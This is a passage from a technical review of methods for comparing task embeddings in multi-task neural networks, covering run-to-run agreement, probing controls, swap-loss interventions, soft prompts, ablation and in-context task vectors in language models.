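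In the reverse experiment, Bai and colleagues put recurrent weights from a picture network into a network that received symbols. The activity entering the recurrent layer could then match that of ordinary symbol networks while the dynamics still differed. So similarity at the first layer was neither necessary nor sufficient for similar dynamics later. Bai and colleagues compared networks, not tasks, so their results don't show whether related tasks stayed close. But the results are a good reason not to infer similarity in later layers from similarity in the first.

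In *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating*, Flesch, Nagy and colleagues (2022) trained a network with one hidden ReLU layer to classify a blob by its horizontal position in one task and its vertical position in the other. The two tasks alternated at random. The weights from the two task inputs to the hidden layer became anticorrelated, and the hidden layer's activity for the two tasks lay along perpendicular lines.

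The ReLU makes hidden units task-selective when their task weights are anticorrelated. A unit that responds to horizontal position can receive a positive weight from the horizontal task and a negative one from the vertical task. The negative weight pushes the unit's input below zero, so it is silent during the vertical task, when horizontal position doesn't matter. About 20% of hidden units became selective for one task in this way. When the network learned the tasks one after the other, the task weights did not become anticorrelated, the hidden layer responded alike in both tasks, and the network forgot the first task.

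The hidden layer therefore changed the relation between the tasks from opposite to orthogonal. Two tasks have only one distance between them, so the experiment can't show whether the hidden layer would preserve the similarity structure among a larger set of tasks.

### A peak in the middle layers

What tasks have in common is often clearest in the middle layers of a deep network. Blumer, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021), in *Using a Cross-Task Grid of Linear Probes to Interpret CNN Model Predictions*, trained 93 separate networks on photographs of the retina, each to predict one variable, such as age or blood pressure. They used linear probes at 19 layers of every network to predict all 93 variables. For variables a network had not learned, accuracy usually rose towards the middle layers and then fell. For the variable it had learned, accuracy levelled off or kept rising. The last layers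 seem to lose information that other tasks need. However, these networks had no task embedding and, unlike a shared network, did not have to keep enough information for more than one task.

*Large Language Models Show Signs of Alignment with Human Neurocognition* (2025) found a similar profile using distance matrices. Several language models completed 400 abstract puzzles built from eight types of pattern. The study correlated each layer's distance matrix with an ideal one in which only puzzles of the same type are alike. The correlation was negligible in early layers, peaked on average 48% of the way through the network, and declined towards the output. Models with a higher peak also solved more puzzles (r = 0.71). Because the eight types are variants of one task, this is only indirect evidence about separate tasks, but it fits the earlier finding that transformers represent task identity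 most cleanly in their middle layers.

If multi-task networks follow the same pattern, comparing the embedding table only with the last hidden layer would make the similarity structure look weaker than it is in earlier layers.

### The missing comparison

None of these recurrent-network studies correlates distances between rows of an embedding table with distances between tasks at later stages, and neither do the studies of the control agents, the word-labelling network or the wind-power network. The claim that related tasks stay close in deep layers is therefore untested for all of these networks.

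The 15 tasks that Driscoll and colleagues used would be a good place to start, especially since a similar set is now part of the *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark*. The embedding table would have one row per task, giving 105 pairwise distances. One could correlate these with the distances between the network's states at the end of the context period, and then with the distances in each later period the tasks share. For the later periods, the comparison would need two versions, one matched by stimulus and one by response. Each correlation would also need a control network that keeps the trained table but has random recurrent weights.

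## Checking embeddings against known task properties and repeated training

Two tasks can stay close from the embedding table to the last layer for reasons unrelated to what they require. They may both have little data, take inputs from the same kind of text, or have rows in the table that happened to start near each other. Two checks help tell these cases apart. One compares the similarity structure with task properties known before training. The other retrains the network from a different random start and looks for the same structure.

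### 101 language tasks in one network

Sileo and Moens made both checks in 2021. Their language model, RoBERTa, dates from 2019 and is tiny by today's standards, so the exact numbers are mostly outdated, but the methods still apply. They trained its adapters on 101 text-classification tasks at once, with a 32-number embedding for each task. The network averaged 79.7% accuracy, compared with 76.9% for models fine-tuned separately on each task, so the embeddings come from a network that does its tasks well.

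To see how much a task's position depends on chance, Sileo and Moens gave every task three embeddings with different random starting values. At each training step, the network used one of the three, picked at random. Since all three were trained on the same task in the same network, they would have ended up identical if the task alone determined the vector. Sileo and Moens then counted how often an embedding's ten nearest neighbours, by cosine similarity, included another embedding of the same task.

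They also compared separate training runs. For each task, they listed the ten closest other tasks in each of two runs, then divided the number of tasks on both lists by the number on at least one.

| Task type | Copy among ten nearest, same run | Neighbour overlap, different runs |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 62.0% | 20.2% |
| Acceptability | 57.1% | 19.4% |
| Emotion | 47.6% | 26.3% |
| Discourse | 45.7% | 11.6% |
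| Inference between sentences | 37.5% | 14.1% |
| Other | 34.8% | 10.2% |
| Paraphrase detection | 31.5% | 14.3% |
| Facticity | 30.0% | 13.1% |

For random positions, Sileo and Moens give a rate of 1% within a run, which looks too low for the measure they describe. Each of the 303 embeddings has 302 possible neighbours, two of which are copies. Ten neighbours drawn at random would include at least one copy with probability 1 − (292/302) × (291/301), or about 6.5%. The observed rates are still far above this, so training clearly pulled the copies together.

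Still, for six of the eight task types, most embeddings had no copy nearby, so quite different vectors can evidently work for the same task in one network. The amount of training data doesn't explain which tasks have scattered embeddings. The three copies of a question-classification task with 5,000 training examples nearly coincided, while those of an answer-selection task with 66,000 were spread out.

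Two unrelated lists of ten neighbours, each drawn from the same 100 other tasks, would share one task on average. One shared task out of the 19 distinct tasks in the two lists is an overlap of 5.3%, and averaging the overlap over all possible numbers of shared tasks gives 5.5%. The reported overlaps of 10% to 26% between runs correspond to roughly two to four shared neighbours out of ten. That is better than chance, but conclusions drawn from a task's neighbours in one run would rest mostly on tasks that are no longer neighbours in the next. Part of the disagreement may be harmless, since runs can arrange their embedding tables differently and still behave the same.

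### Probing for task properties

Sileo and Moens then trained logistic-regression probes on 100 of the embeddings and tested them on the one left out, repeating this for every task. For comparison, they probed the average of a language model's output over all the texts of a task, which uses no labels and no multi-task training.

| Property | Most common class | Learned embedding | Average input text | Both together |
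|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task type | 20.8% | 45.7% | 50.6% | 60.4% |
| Domain of the text | 27.8% | 41.8% | 78.3% | 71.5% |
| Text length | 24.8% | 32.8% | 60.3% | 53.6% |
| One text or two per example | 63.4% | 62.2% | 82.3% | 76.3% |
| Number of examples | 62.4% | 51.5% | 59.3% | 60.4% |

The learned embedding seems to encode task type and domain well when compared with always guessing the most common class. But the average input text did better on task type, domain and length. This was almost inevitable for domain, because Sileo and Moens defined the domains by clustering averaged text vectors. The result for task type is more troubling because tasks of one type often use one kind of text, so an embedding that reflected only the texts could also score well above the 20.8% baseline.

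The last column is the best evidence for the learned embedding. Adding the embedding to the text vector raised accuracy on task type by ten points, so it seems to contain information about task type that the texts don't. Adding it lowered accuracy on domain, length and number of texts, as extra irrelevant numbers tend to do, which makes the rise for task type harder to dismiss. But with 101 tasks, each accuracy has a standard error of up to five points.

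The result for the number of examples is only weak evidence that dataset size doesn't organise the embeddings. Sileo and Moens say they divided the tasks into quartiles, but the largest class holds 62.4% of the tasks, when it should hold about 25%. With classes this uneven, a probe can pick up real information and still score below a constant guess. A linear probe would also miss one likely effect of size, which is that the embeddings of tasks with little data stay near the centre in every direction. Achille and colleagues found something similar in Task2Vec, whose vectors grow longer as a task's dataset grows. Correlating the length of each centred embedding with the logarithm of its task's number of examples would test for this effect directly.

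Sileo and Moens also ran the probe in reverse, building task embeddings from known properties such as type, domain and text length. They did this for seven tasks from GLUE, a standard language benchmark whose tasks they had left out of training. The network averaged 70.4% on these seven, compared with 68.2% when it used the average embedding of other tasks of the same type. Nearly all of the gain came from one task, spotting duplicate questions, where accuracy rose from 57.0% to 71.1%. The average gain on the other six was 0.2 points, so properties beyond the task type hardly helped there.

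### Forty tasks on the same photographs

Agreement between runs was much higher in *Simplifying Multi-Task Architectures Through Task-Specific Normalization* (Suteu and Serban, December 2025). Suteu and Serban trained seven image networks from different random starts on 40 yes-or-no questions about faces, such as whether the person is smiling. For each network, they computed the cosine similarity between every pair of tasks. The Spearman correlation between the similarity matrices of two runs averaged 0.8.

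Converting between correlation and neighbour overlap allows a rough comparison of the two studies. If similarities are approximately normally distributed and correlate at 0.8 between runs, the overlap of ten neighbours out of 100 should be about 40%. The language study's overlaps of 10% to 26% would correspond to correlations of about 0.2 to 0.6.

The vectors are of a different kind, however, and this probably accounts for much of the gap. In Suteu and Serban's network, all tasks share the convolutional filters, but each task multiplies the standardised output x̂_i of filter i by its own gate:

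output_i = σ(γ_ti) x̂_i

The function σ keeps the gate between 0 and 1. A task's vector is the list of its gates for all filters. Each number therefore controls one particular filter, and no learned matrix between the vector and the network could undo a rearrangement of the tasks. Filters can still be rescaled without changing the outputs, but that only changes how much each filter contributes to the cosine.

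The gates also all start at 0.5, so differences between them can't come from different random starting values, as they can in most embedding tables. All 40 tasks use the same photographs, so the similarities can't be due to different inputs or different amounts of data.

The structure depended on the gates' learning rate, which Suteu and Serban set to 100 times that of the other weights. At the ordinary rate, the gates stayed close to 0.5 and hardly differed between tasks.

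Suteu and Serban combined the seven runs into ten clusters of attributes, based on how often each pair fell into the same cluster, and judged the clusters by reading the list. *CRLoMTL* (2026) sorts the same 40 attributes by hand according to meaning, so the two groupings can be compared numerically. Its groups for hair, facial hair, expression and makeup contain 59 pairs of attributes. Of these, 34 (58%) also share one of Suteu and Serban's clusters, whereas only 75 of all 780 possible pairs (9.6%) do. The five facial-hair attributes form exactly the same group in both papers, but the five makeup attributes are spread over four of Suteu and Serban's clusters.

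Suteu and Serban suggest that the network groups attributes by their position on the face. This fits hair and beards, but one cluster contains baldness, double chins and neckties, which aren't next to each other in a photograph and probably tend to occur in the same people. Co-occurrence can't explain every cluster either, because black hair and blond hair share one although hardly anyone has both. Correlating the labels across photographs, and comparing the absolute values of those correlations with the task similarities, would show how much of the similarity the labels alone account for.

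### Biological taxonomy and published task relations

Outside standards are more convincing than a list of clusters that looks sensible. Achille and colleagues had one for species classification. Each of their tasks was to tell apart the species within one group, such as rodents or a family of birds. The distance between two tasks in the biological taxonomy is the distance between their closest species in the tree of life:

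d_tax(a, b) = min d(i, j) over species i in task a and j in task b

For each task, Achille and colleagues took the k nearest tasks by Task2Vec and averaged their taxonomic distance from that task, for values of k up to about 125. They compared the resulting curve with the best possible one, obtained by using the taxonomy itself to choose the neighbours. The two curves rose together but didn't coincide. The researchers call the correlation good but don't give a coefficient. They attribute the mismatches to closely related species that need different visual features and to tasks with too few samples.

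The agreement with the taxonomy is weak evidence that Task2Vec captures what the tasks require, because the tasks also use different photographs. A vector that described only the photographs would also place the bird tasks together and apart from the rodent task. Achille and colleagues tested this with an input-only baseline, the network's average activation over a task's images. It produced similar clusters on the main collection of species photographs.

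The clothing tasks are a better test because they share the same photographs and differ only in their labels. The input-only baseline put them all in one shapeless group, while Task2Vec placed recognising jeans, denim and ripped clothes close together, even though these are separate categories (garment, material and style). There was no taxonomy of clothing tasks to score the result against.

In *Task Switching Network for Multi-task Learning*, Sun, Probst and colleagues compared learned task embeddings with published task relations. Their network performs every task with one encoder and one decoder. Each task has a fixed code that is orthogonal to all the others. Eight fully connected layers turn this code into an embedding, which sets the scale and offset of the decoder's features. Because the codes are equally far apart, any similarity between the embeddings must arise in those eight layers.

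Sun and colleagues trained the network on 20 vision tasks with the same images and clustered the task embeddings by cosine similarity. They compared the resulting tree by eye with three published ones, including Dwivedi and Roig's. In all of them, two-dimensional and three-dimensional tasks tended to form separate groups, and simple tasks such as removing noise were separate from semantic ones. Sun and colleagues call the similarity striking, but they used only a single set of embeddings. The 20 tasks give 190 pairwise distances, so they could easily have added a matrix correlation and tested it by shuffling the task labels.

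When tasks share the same images, differences in input can't explain how their embeddings group, but differences in output still might. In a smaller network with five tasks, the embeddings for object segmentation and body-part segmentation grouped together first, followed by saliency, then edges and finally surface normals. Sun and colleagues interpret this order as a ranking of how semantic the tasks are. It also fits the tasks' output formats. For each pixel, the two segmentation tasks choose among several classes, saliency and edges need one number, and surface normals need three numbers that give a direction. Output format is therefore another mundane explanation to consider, along with dataset size and input text.

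### Controlling for inputs and relatives

Studies of language embeddings show that a stricter control can greatly change probing results. Multilingual networks often learn a vector for each language, which plays the same role as a task embedding. Several studies had reported that probes could read grammatical properties from these vectors, such as whether adjectives come before nouns. Östling and Kurfalı (2023), in *Language Embeddings Sometimes Contain Typological Generalizations*, suspected that the probes relied on a shortcut. If the Dutch vector is close to the German one because the two languages share vocabulary, a probe trained on German will predict Dutch word order correctly even if the vectors contain no information about word order.

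They tested vectors from earlier work and from their own networks, trained on Bible translations in 1,295 languages, as follows:

1. Choose one test language from each language family.
2. For each test language, remove from the training set every language of the same family, every language of the same large geographic area and every language with which it may have had long-distance contact.
3. From what remains, draw one training language per family, so that large families don't dominate.
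4. Train the probe once with the correct labels and once with shuffled labels.
5. Repeat the whole procedure 401 times and compare the two sets of accuracies.

Most of the earlier vectors and most of their own no longer showed any sign of grammatical generalisation. Some of their networks did pass this strict procedure with high accuracy.

Tasks, like languages, can be grouped into families. Among Sileo and Moens's 101 tasks, nine come from one collection of linguistic tests and five from another. Leaving out one task at a time keeps the other tasks from its collection in the training set, so a probe may succeed just by recognising the collection. Leaving out a whole collection at a time would be equivalent to leaving out a language family.

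The best control is to give all tasks the same inputs, as in the face and clothing studies. Where this isn't possible, one can compare a task with two others, one that shares only its question and one that shares only its type of text. For example, Sileo and Moens's collection includes tweet sentiment, film-review sentiment and tweet irony. If the embedding for tweet sentiment is closer to the one for film-review sentiment than to the one for tweet irony, the embeddings reflect the question more than the text. The reverse would mean they reflect the text more. Comparing a dozen such triples would be more informative than plotting all 101 tasks.

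A statistical correction is the fallback. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* subtracts from a similarity matrix K the part that the similarity of the inputs, K₀, predicts:

K′ = K − αK₀

where α is the number that makes the sum of the squared entries of K′ as small as possible. In the earlier example of image networks, this left the two random networks with a similarity of 0.43 and the pretrained and fine-tuned pair with 0.72.

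For tasks, K₀ could hold the distances between their average inputs. It is best to subtract the mean from each list of distances first, since otherwise α mainly reflects the average distance. Correcting both the embedding distances and the outside standard then gives a partial correlation:

r = ( r_es − r_ei r_si ) / √( (1 − r_ei²)(1 − r_si²) )

Here e stands for the embeddings, s for the standard and i for the inputs. Suppose the embeddings correlate at 0.5 with a human grouping of the tasks. If the inputs correlate at 0.6 with the embeddings and at 0.7 with the grouping, the partial correlation between the embeddings and the grouping is (0.5 − 0.42)/0.57 ≈ 0.14. The correction removes only what the chosen input distance measures, so a poor measure leaves some of the confounding. Shuffling labels to get a p-value for the partial correlation also has the weaknesses of the partial Mantel test.

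### Planting a known similarity

Researchers can also design the tasks so that some are more alike than others. *Compressed Hierarchical Representations for Multi-Task Learning and Task Clustering* (Machado de Freitas, Berg and colleagues, 2022) does this with handwritten digits, using the same images for every task. One task might be to say whether an image shows a 2, a 9, a 4 or none of these, and another to do the same for 2, 9 and 0. Because these tasks share two of their three digits, their embeddings should end up closer to each other than to the embedding of a task about 8, 7 and 3.

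The network turns each image into four numbers, and each task adds a learned amount of random noise to each number. These four noise amounts form the task vector, which is again not an ordinary embedding. A penalty of strength β shrinks as the noise grows, so a task keeps only the numbers it needs. Two tasks are similar if they add noise to the same numbers.

Machado de Freitas and colleagues ran 50 trials with different digits and counted a trial as a success only if every planted pair was closer together than any two tasks from different pairs. The success rate was 96% at β = 0.1, 88% at 0.05, and 68% at 0.01. Four tasks in two pairs have six distances between them, so if all orderings of those distances were equally likely, a trial would succeed by chance 1 time in 15. When they instead trained the network with a fixed amount of noise and learned the task-specific amounts afterwards, the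 success rate fell to between 32% and 56%.

Even in this simple case, the similarity appeared only with suitable settings. In a separate comparison, the tasks clustered at β = 0.01 and 0.1 but not at 0 or 0.5, and clustering came with a drop of at least 9.3% in average accuracy. The network that performs its tasks best may not have the task vectors that are easiest to interpret.

Suteu and Serban also built in a known similarity between tasks. They trained a network to estimate depth in indoor scenes, with a second depth task whose labels had random noise added. With little noise, the two tasks had very similar gates, and the similarity fell as the noise grew. Suteu and Serban conclude that the gates track how related the tasks are. But noise that averages to zero doesn't change the right answer, because the best prediction of a noisy depth is still the true depth. The two tasks therefore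 required the same predictions at every noise level, even though their gates diverged. The experiment is better evidence that label quality affects task vectors, so label quality is another property to check before interpreting a distance between them.

Planted tasks are easy to add to any multi-task network. One can split an existing task's data into two equal halves and give each half its own row in the embedding table, then do the same with a nine-to-one split. If the equal halves don't become close neighbours, one can learn little about the other tasks from distances in that table. If only the unequal parts end up far apart, dataset size is affecting the embeddings.

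### What disagreement between runs means

Repeated training runs can produce different embeddings even when each reflects real structure in the task. *Context Staircase* (2026) trained the same network on the same data with ten random seeds, and the final token embeddings formed different arrangements. Each one matched a single frequency component of the same underlying pattern, but the frequency varied from seed to seed. As an illustration, twelve items can be spaced evenly around a circle in order, which puts item 0 next to items 1 and 11. At five times that frequency, each item sits five places after the previous one, which is just as regular but puts item 0 next to items 5 and 7.

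Hidden layers may be more consistent than embedding tables. In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026), networks trained on the same two tasks from different seeds had a CKA of at least 0.89, and agreement between seeds rose with the number of tasks. *PolyPythias* (2025) reports that the representations of language models also stayed similar when pretraining was repeated with new seeds. It measured how many bits probes needed to describe the correct labels, and compared the result with random vectors. Neither paper measured distances between task embeddings, but their results are a good reason to repeat the comparison between runs at every layer. If the later layers agree and the embedding tables don't, the arrangement in any one table is due to chance, and the rest of the network compensates for it.

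Agreement between runs also limits how well a single run can match an outside standard. Suppose that each run's distances are a common structure plus independent noise, and that two runs correlate at r. A single run then correlates with the common structure at √r on average, and its expected correlation with anything outside the network can't be higher. This limit is 0.89 for r = 0.8, as in the face study, and 0.45 for r = 0.2. With r = 0.2, a correlation of 0.4 with a human grouping would therefore be close to the limit.

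Averaging the distance matrices of k runs raises the ceiling to

√( k r / (1 + (k − 1) r) )

If the correlation between runs is r = 0.2, the average of seven runs should correlate at 0.80 with the structure they share. This estimate holds only if the runs scatter around one common structure. If they settle into several distinct arrangements, as in *Context Staircase*, the average resembles none of them. The correlations between individual pairs of runs should therefore be checked first. If some pairs agree almost perfectly and others not at all, the runs should be grouped before averaging. Seven runs give 21 pairs, but each run appears in six of them, so the uncertainty of the average pairwise correlation should be estimated by resampling whole runs.

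## Changing the task vector and measuring the network's behaviour

Distances and probes can't establish whether a network uses the information in a task vector. Testing this requires changing the vector and measuring how the outputs respond. Copying a wind farm's embedding to a new farm was one such intervention, though the aim was to improve forecasts.

### Four interventions

The simplest intervention is to swap two tasks' embeddings. One runs the network on task p's inputs with task q's embedding, scores the outputs against task p's correct answers, and then does the reverse. If embedding similarity reflects shared computation, performance should drop little when the two embeddings are close and a lot when they are far apart.

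Swapping embeddings is a weaker test of shared computation when the embedding is the network's only information about the task. The network then performs task q on task p's inputs, so the loss measures how well task q's answers serve for task p. An anti task, which requires pointing away from a stimulus, may share most of its computation with the ordinary version and still fail completely after a swap. The swap is more informative about computation in a network like Sileo and Moens's, where each task keeps its own classifier and the swap changes only the processing before it.

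One can also move gradually from one embedding to the other, as Driscoll and colleagues did to follow fixed points, and score both tasks at each step. If the tasks share computation, performance should shift smoothly from p to q. If both tasks fail halfway, the network probably treats the two embeddings as separate instructions. But a smooth transition between nearby embeddings doesn't by itself show shared computation, because a short step changes little unless the network is very sensitive to the task vector. As a control, one can take a step of the same length from w_p in a random direction, which should harm performance more than a step towards a related task.

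Removing a direction tests whether the network uses a particular property. Let u be a direction of length 1, such as the one along which a probe separates syntactic from semantic tasks, and let w̄ be the average embedding. Then

w′ = w − ( (w − w̄) · u ) u

gives every task the same value along u and leaves the rest of its vector alone. If the network uses the property, a word-labelling network should start to confuse syntactic with semantic labels but still tell two part-of-speech schemes apart. Removing random directions along which the tasks vary equally should not have this effect. It is best to do this on the transformed embeddings, because a function-preserving change to the table alters which directions are perpendicular to u.

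The fourth intervention replaces the task vector at a later layer. Replacing the whole activation is uninformative in a plain feedforward network, since the later layers then receive exactly what task q would have given them. One can exchange only the task effect, the part of the activation that remains after averaging over inputs:

h′(x) = h(x, p) − a(p) + a(q)

If the outputs become those of task q, the later layers must be using this average effect to determine the task. If the outputs stay the same, the later layers get the task from its interaction with the input or from another source, such as a second copy of the embedding. Swapping task effects between tasks that share computation from this layer onwards should reduce performance only slightly.

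### The swap-loss matrix

To compare interventions with distances, we need one number per pair of tasks. Let s_i(j) be the score on task i when the network receives task j's embedding, and c_i the score expected from guessing. The swap loss is

L_ij = ( s_i(i) − s_i(j) ) / ( s_i(i) − c_i )

The performance lost by using the wrong embedding can be divided by the largest possible loss, which is the drop from normal performance to chance. The result is 0 if the wrong embedding does no harm and 1 if performance falls to chance. Without this division, tasks that the network does badly could look robust merely because their performance has little room to fall.

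Here is an invented example with three yes-or-no tasks, where guessing gives 50%:

| Task performed (invented accuracies) | Film sentiment's embedding | Tweet sentiment's embedding | Tweet irony's embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film sentiment | 90% | 86% | 60% |
| Tweet sentiment | 80% | 90% | 62% |
| Tweet irony | 50% | 52% | 70% |

Film sentiment loses 4 of a possible 40 points with tweet sentiment's embedding, so its swap loss is 0.10. The reverse swap loses 10 of 40 points, or 0.25. Averaging the two directions gives one loss for each pair:

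| Pair (invented) | Embedding distance | Average swap loss |
|---|---|---|
| Film sentiment, tweet sentiment | 2.0 | 0.18 |
| Film sentiment, tweet irony | 2.5 | 0.88 |
| Tweet sentiment, tweet irony | 1.0 | 0.80 |

The correlation between distance and loss is −0.09. The two tweet tasks have the closest embeddings, yet the network needs each task's own embedding to perform it well, whereas the embeddings of the two sentiment tasks are nearly interchangeable. In such a network, the distances would reflect the type of text more than what the network does with it.

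A real analysis needs more than three tasks, because with only three the p-value can't fall below 1/6. For 36 wind farms, the matrix takes 36 × 36 = 1,296 evaluations and no training. Distances between transformed embeddings are again the safer choice, because changes to the embedding table that preserve the network's function affect neither these distances nor the swap losses.

Averaging the swap losses in the two directions can hide a large asymmetry. In *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025) trained vectors that make a language model write out a name from one of its own internal activations. One vector was for doing this from the activation alone, and another was for when the original text was also in view. Each worked best on its own task, with 64% and 93% of names correct, respectively. Swapping the vectors lowered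 these figures to 41% and 15%. If chance is zero, the swap losses are 0.36 and 0.84, and a single distance between the two vectors cannot match both.

### Learned prompts that stand for tasks

A soft prompt is a short series of learned vectors placed before a text to make a frozen language model perform a task. *SPoT* (2021) treats these prompts as task embeddings and reports that similar tasks cluster by cosine similarity. It also reports that prompts transfer to other tasks. Using the best of 48 source prompts for each target task raised the average score on ten tasks from 74.7 to 80.7.

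In *On Transferability of Prompt Tuning for Natural Language Processing*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2021) trained a prompt for each of 17 tasks and reused it unchanged on the others. They divided each resulting score by the score the same task got with its own prompt, effectively producing a swap matrix. Prompts generally worked well on tasks of the same type, such as sentiment analysis, but often did no better than random vectors on other types.

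For each target task, Su and colleagues then ranked the source prompts by similarity and by transferred performance. They compared four similarities between the prompts themselves with one based on activations, which measures how far two prompts switch on the same neurons in the model's top three layers. These are the Spearman correlations with performance for RoBERTa, which could do 13 of the tasks, and the much larger T5:

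| Similarity measure | RoBERTa | T5 |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean, averaged over all pairs of prompt vectors | 0.028 | −0.025 |
| Euclidean, prompt vectors joined in order | 0.226 | 0.129 |
| Cosine, prompt vectors joined in order | 0.248 | 0.316 |
| Cosine, averaged over all pairs | 0.447 | 0.335 |
| Overlap of active neurons | 0.497 | 0.369 |

Su and colleagues conclude that a prompt's effect on the model matters more than its position among the other prompts. However, neuron overlap leads averaged cosine by only 0.05 and 0.03. The choice among the four prompt-based measures made a much bigger difference.

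Much of the overlap may come from neurons that have little to do with the task. When Su and colleagues counted only neurons that were active for all three prompts trained on a task with different seeds, the correlation for T5 rose from 0.369 to 0.463. *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models* (2022) counted only neurons relevant to the tasks, and the average correlation rose from 0.53 to 0.71. Overlap therefore seems to predict behaviour better when irrelevant neurons are excluded. However, these prompts were trained separately and may not behave like task embeddings trained jointly in one table.

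### Bayesian ablation

Removing one unit at a time can be misleading, because the effect may depend on which other units are present. *Understanding Task Representations in Neural Networks via Bayesian Ablation* (Nam, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) therefore tried every combination of units. The network in the study lists the features of 350 animals, and each of its 36 tasks is to list one class of features, such as behaviour or location. The task embedding is a layer of 24 units with values between 0 and 1.

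1. Choose a mask, which is a list of 24 ones and zeros, and multiply the task units by it. A one keeps a unit and a zero removes it. There are 2²⁴ masks, or about 16.8 million.
2. Run the network on all the animals. The score p is the square root of the share of true features it finds times the share of false ones it rejects.
3. Convert the score into odds, p / (1 − p).
4. Divide by the sum of the odds over all masks. This gives the probability of each mask given correct performance, if all masks were equally likely beforehand.

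For example, suppose there are only two units and a task needs the first. The score is 0.95 whenever that unit is kept and 0.5 otherwise, so the odds are 19 and 1. The two masks that keep the first unit each get probability 19/40 = 0.475, and the other two each get 0.025. The first unit is therefore kept with probability 0.95 and the second with probability 0.5, which means the second is irrelevant to the task.

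Nam and colleagues compare tasks by the Wasserstein distance between their mask distributions. Turning one distribution into the other means moving probability between masks. Each amount moved is multiplied by the number of units on which the two masks differ, and the distance is the smallest possible sum of these products. If another task in the example needs the second unit instead of the first, a probability of 0.45 has to move between masks that differ in both units, so the distance is 0.45 × 2 = 0.9.

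Across the 36 tasks, the Spearman correlation between Wasserstein distance and the cosine similarity of the embeddings was 0.89 in absolute value. For a simpler measure, the correlation between two tasks' scores over all masks, the agreement with cosine similarity was only 0.50. Nam and colleagues take the lower figure as a sign that weighting the masks by performance is important.

The 0.89 correlation is weaker support for cosine similarity than it appears. Removing a unit whose value is already near zero changes almost nothing, so a task's mask distribution depends heavily on which units are large, and so does cosine similarity. Nam and colleagues also prefer odds to plain scores partly because odds agree better with existing measures, and the correlation with plain scores was only 0.66.

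Another reason the 0.50 is hard to interpret is that the average mask removes 12 of the 24 units, and only about one mask in 7,000 removes three or fewer. The simpler measure therefore mostly compares the failures of badly damaged networks.

The clearest result is that many individual units had high values for a task but hardly affected performance on it, so distances between these embeddings include differences that matter little to performance. However, mask distributions show only which units two tasks depend on. Two tasks may depend on the same units but require different values, and a swap would show this with far less compute than the nearly 100 GPU-hours that the masks required.

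### Task vectors computed from a prompt

Most language models have no embedding table for tasks. They work out the task from the prompt, and researchers look for an activation that carries the result, called an in-context task vector. Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, used a method that Hendel and colleagues introduced in 2023:

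1. Write a prompt with eight solved examples, such as words and their antonyms, followed by an arbitrary new word and a colon where its answer should begin.
2. Record the activation at that colon at one layer.
3. Write a second prompt that contains a different word and a colon, but no examples.
4. Run the model on the second prompt and overwrite the activation at its colon, at the same layer, with the recorded one.
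5. Let the remaining layers finish and compare the accuracy with that of prompts with and without examples.

Li and colleagues tried several layers on 50 practice words per task and kept the best, usually one near the middle. Function vectors are similar to task vectors, but are added to the activation instead of overwriting it. In a simple version, the vector v is the average activation over prompts with examples minus the average over prompts without them. Adding it changes the activation h to h′ = h + αv, where α sets the strength.

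On 12 of 14 simple tasks, the inserted vectors restored much of the accuracy that examples would give, and vectors from prompts with more examples worked better. Only vectors from the colon just before the answer worked reliably. Those from other formatting tokens, such as the letter "Q" or the line break, had almost no effect on most tasks. But a linear decoder could identify the task almost perfectly from nearly all of these tokens once the prompt contained a full example. A distance matrix computed at the line break might therefore show clear task structure that the model can't use there to perform the task.

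When a prompt called for different operations on successive words, the vector before the answer usually supported only the first. If the same operation applied to every word, the vector often worked for the whole answer. On the two remaining simple tasks, which involved counting, inserted vectors recovered less than half of the accuracy achieved with 32 examples.

In *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) suggest that some failures may occur because an inserted vector acts like a single example blended from all the original ones. In a simplified transformer, one example gives a matrix W of rank one, which sends every input to a multiple of the same vector. If W maps x to y and y to x, then x and y are both multiples of that vector, and both mappings can hold only if y = x or y = −x. One vector should therefore fail on most tasks that work in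 both directions.

Experiments with a language model fit this prediction. With ten examples in the prompt, the model always switched letters to the opposite case, but with an inserted vector it was right only 55% of the time. Vectors for switching in only one direction reached at least 91%. Producing antonyms, which might correspond to y = −x, still worked in 73% of cases. A failed insertion is therefore poor evidence that a model doesn't represent a task, because the information may not fit into one vector.

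### Different vectors with the same effect

Morand and colleagues trained a separate vector for activations from each layer of their model. The vectors were not very similar by cosine, but the one for layer 20 also produced sensible names from activations at other layers. This result comes from a single example sentence, and they fed every vector in at the model's input, so it doesn't show that vectors can be moved freely between layers.

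In a much larger study, *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) extracted function vectors from eight wordings of each of 12 tasks in six language models and tested each vector on the other wordings of the same task. The correlation between cosine similarity and accuracy ranged from −0.20 to 0.13 across models. After accounting for the task, cosine similarity explained at most another 1.1% of the variation in accuracy. A vector's performance on its own wording was a far better predictor, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.93. Nadaf didn't exchange vectors between tasks, so these results don't show whether cosine similarity predicts which tasks are interchangeable.

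Nadaf also cites Goldman-Wetzler and Turner, who found more than 800 nearly perpendicular vectors that all induced the same behaviour. The distances between such vectors do not indicate how differently they make the model behave.

The parts of a model that represent a task can depend on the prompt's wording. According to earlier work by Davidson and colleagues, function vectors come from mostly different attention heads (components that move information between tokens) when the prompt gives instructions than when it gives examples. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) identified another kind of task representation, in heads whose outputs correspond to words that describe the task, such as "opposite" for antonyms. On average, 73% of these heads were the same for instructions and examples. Two prompts for the same task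 can therefore look similar or different depending on which heads one measures.

Related tasks also shared many of these heads. But inserting the heads' activations from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, did not make the model perform the intended task, such as naming the country's capital. Two tasks can therefore use many of the same heads without being interchangeable.

These results confirm that a large distance between two vectors is poor evidence that the network treats them differently. A small distance is better evidence of similar behaviour, but it has to be very small, because two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.8 still differ by 63% of that length. It therefore makes sense to report swap losses beside the distances and to list the pairs for which the two measures give conflicting results. In a language model, insertion should come first,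 to find a token and layer where the vector has an effect.

### Vectors outside the normal range

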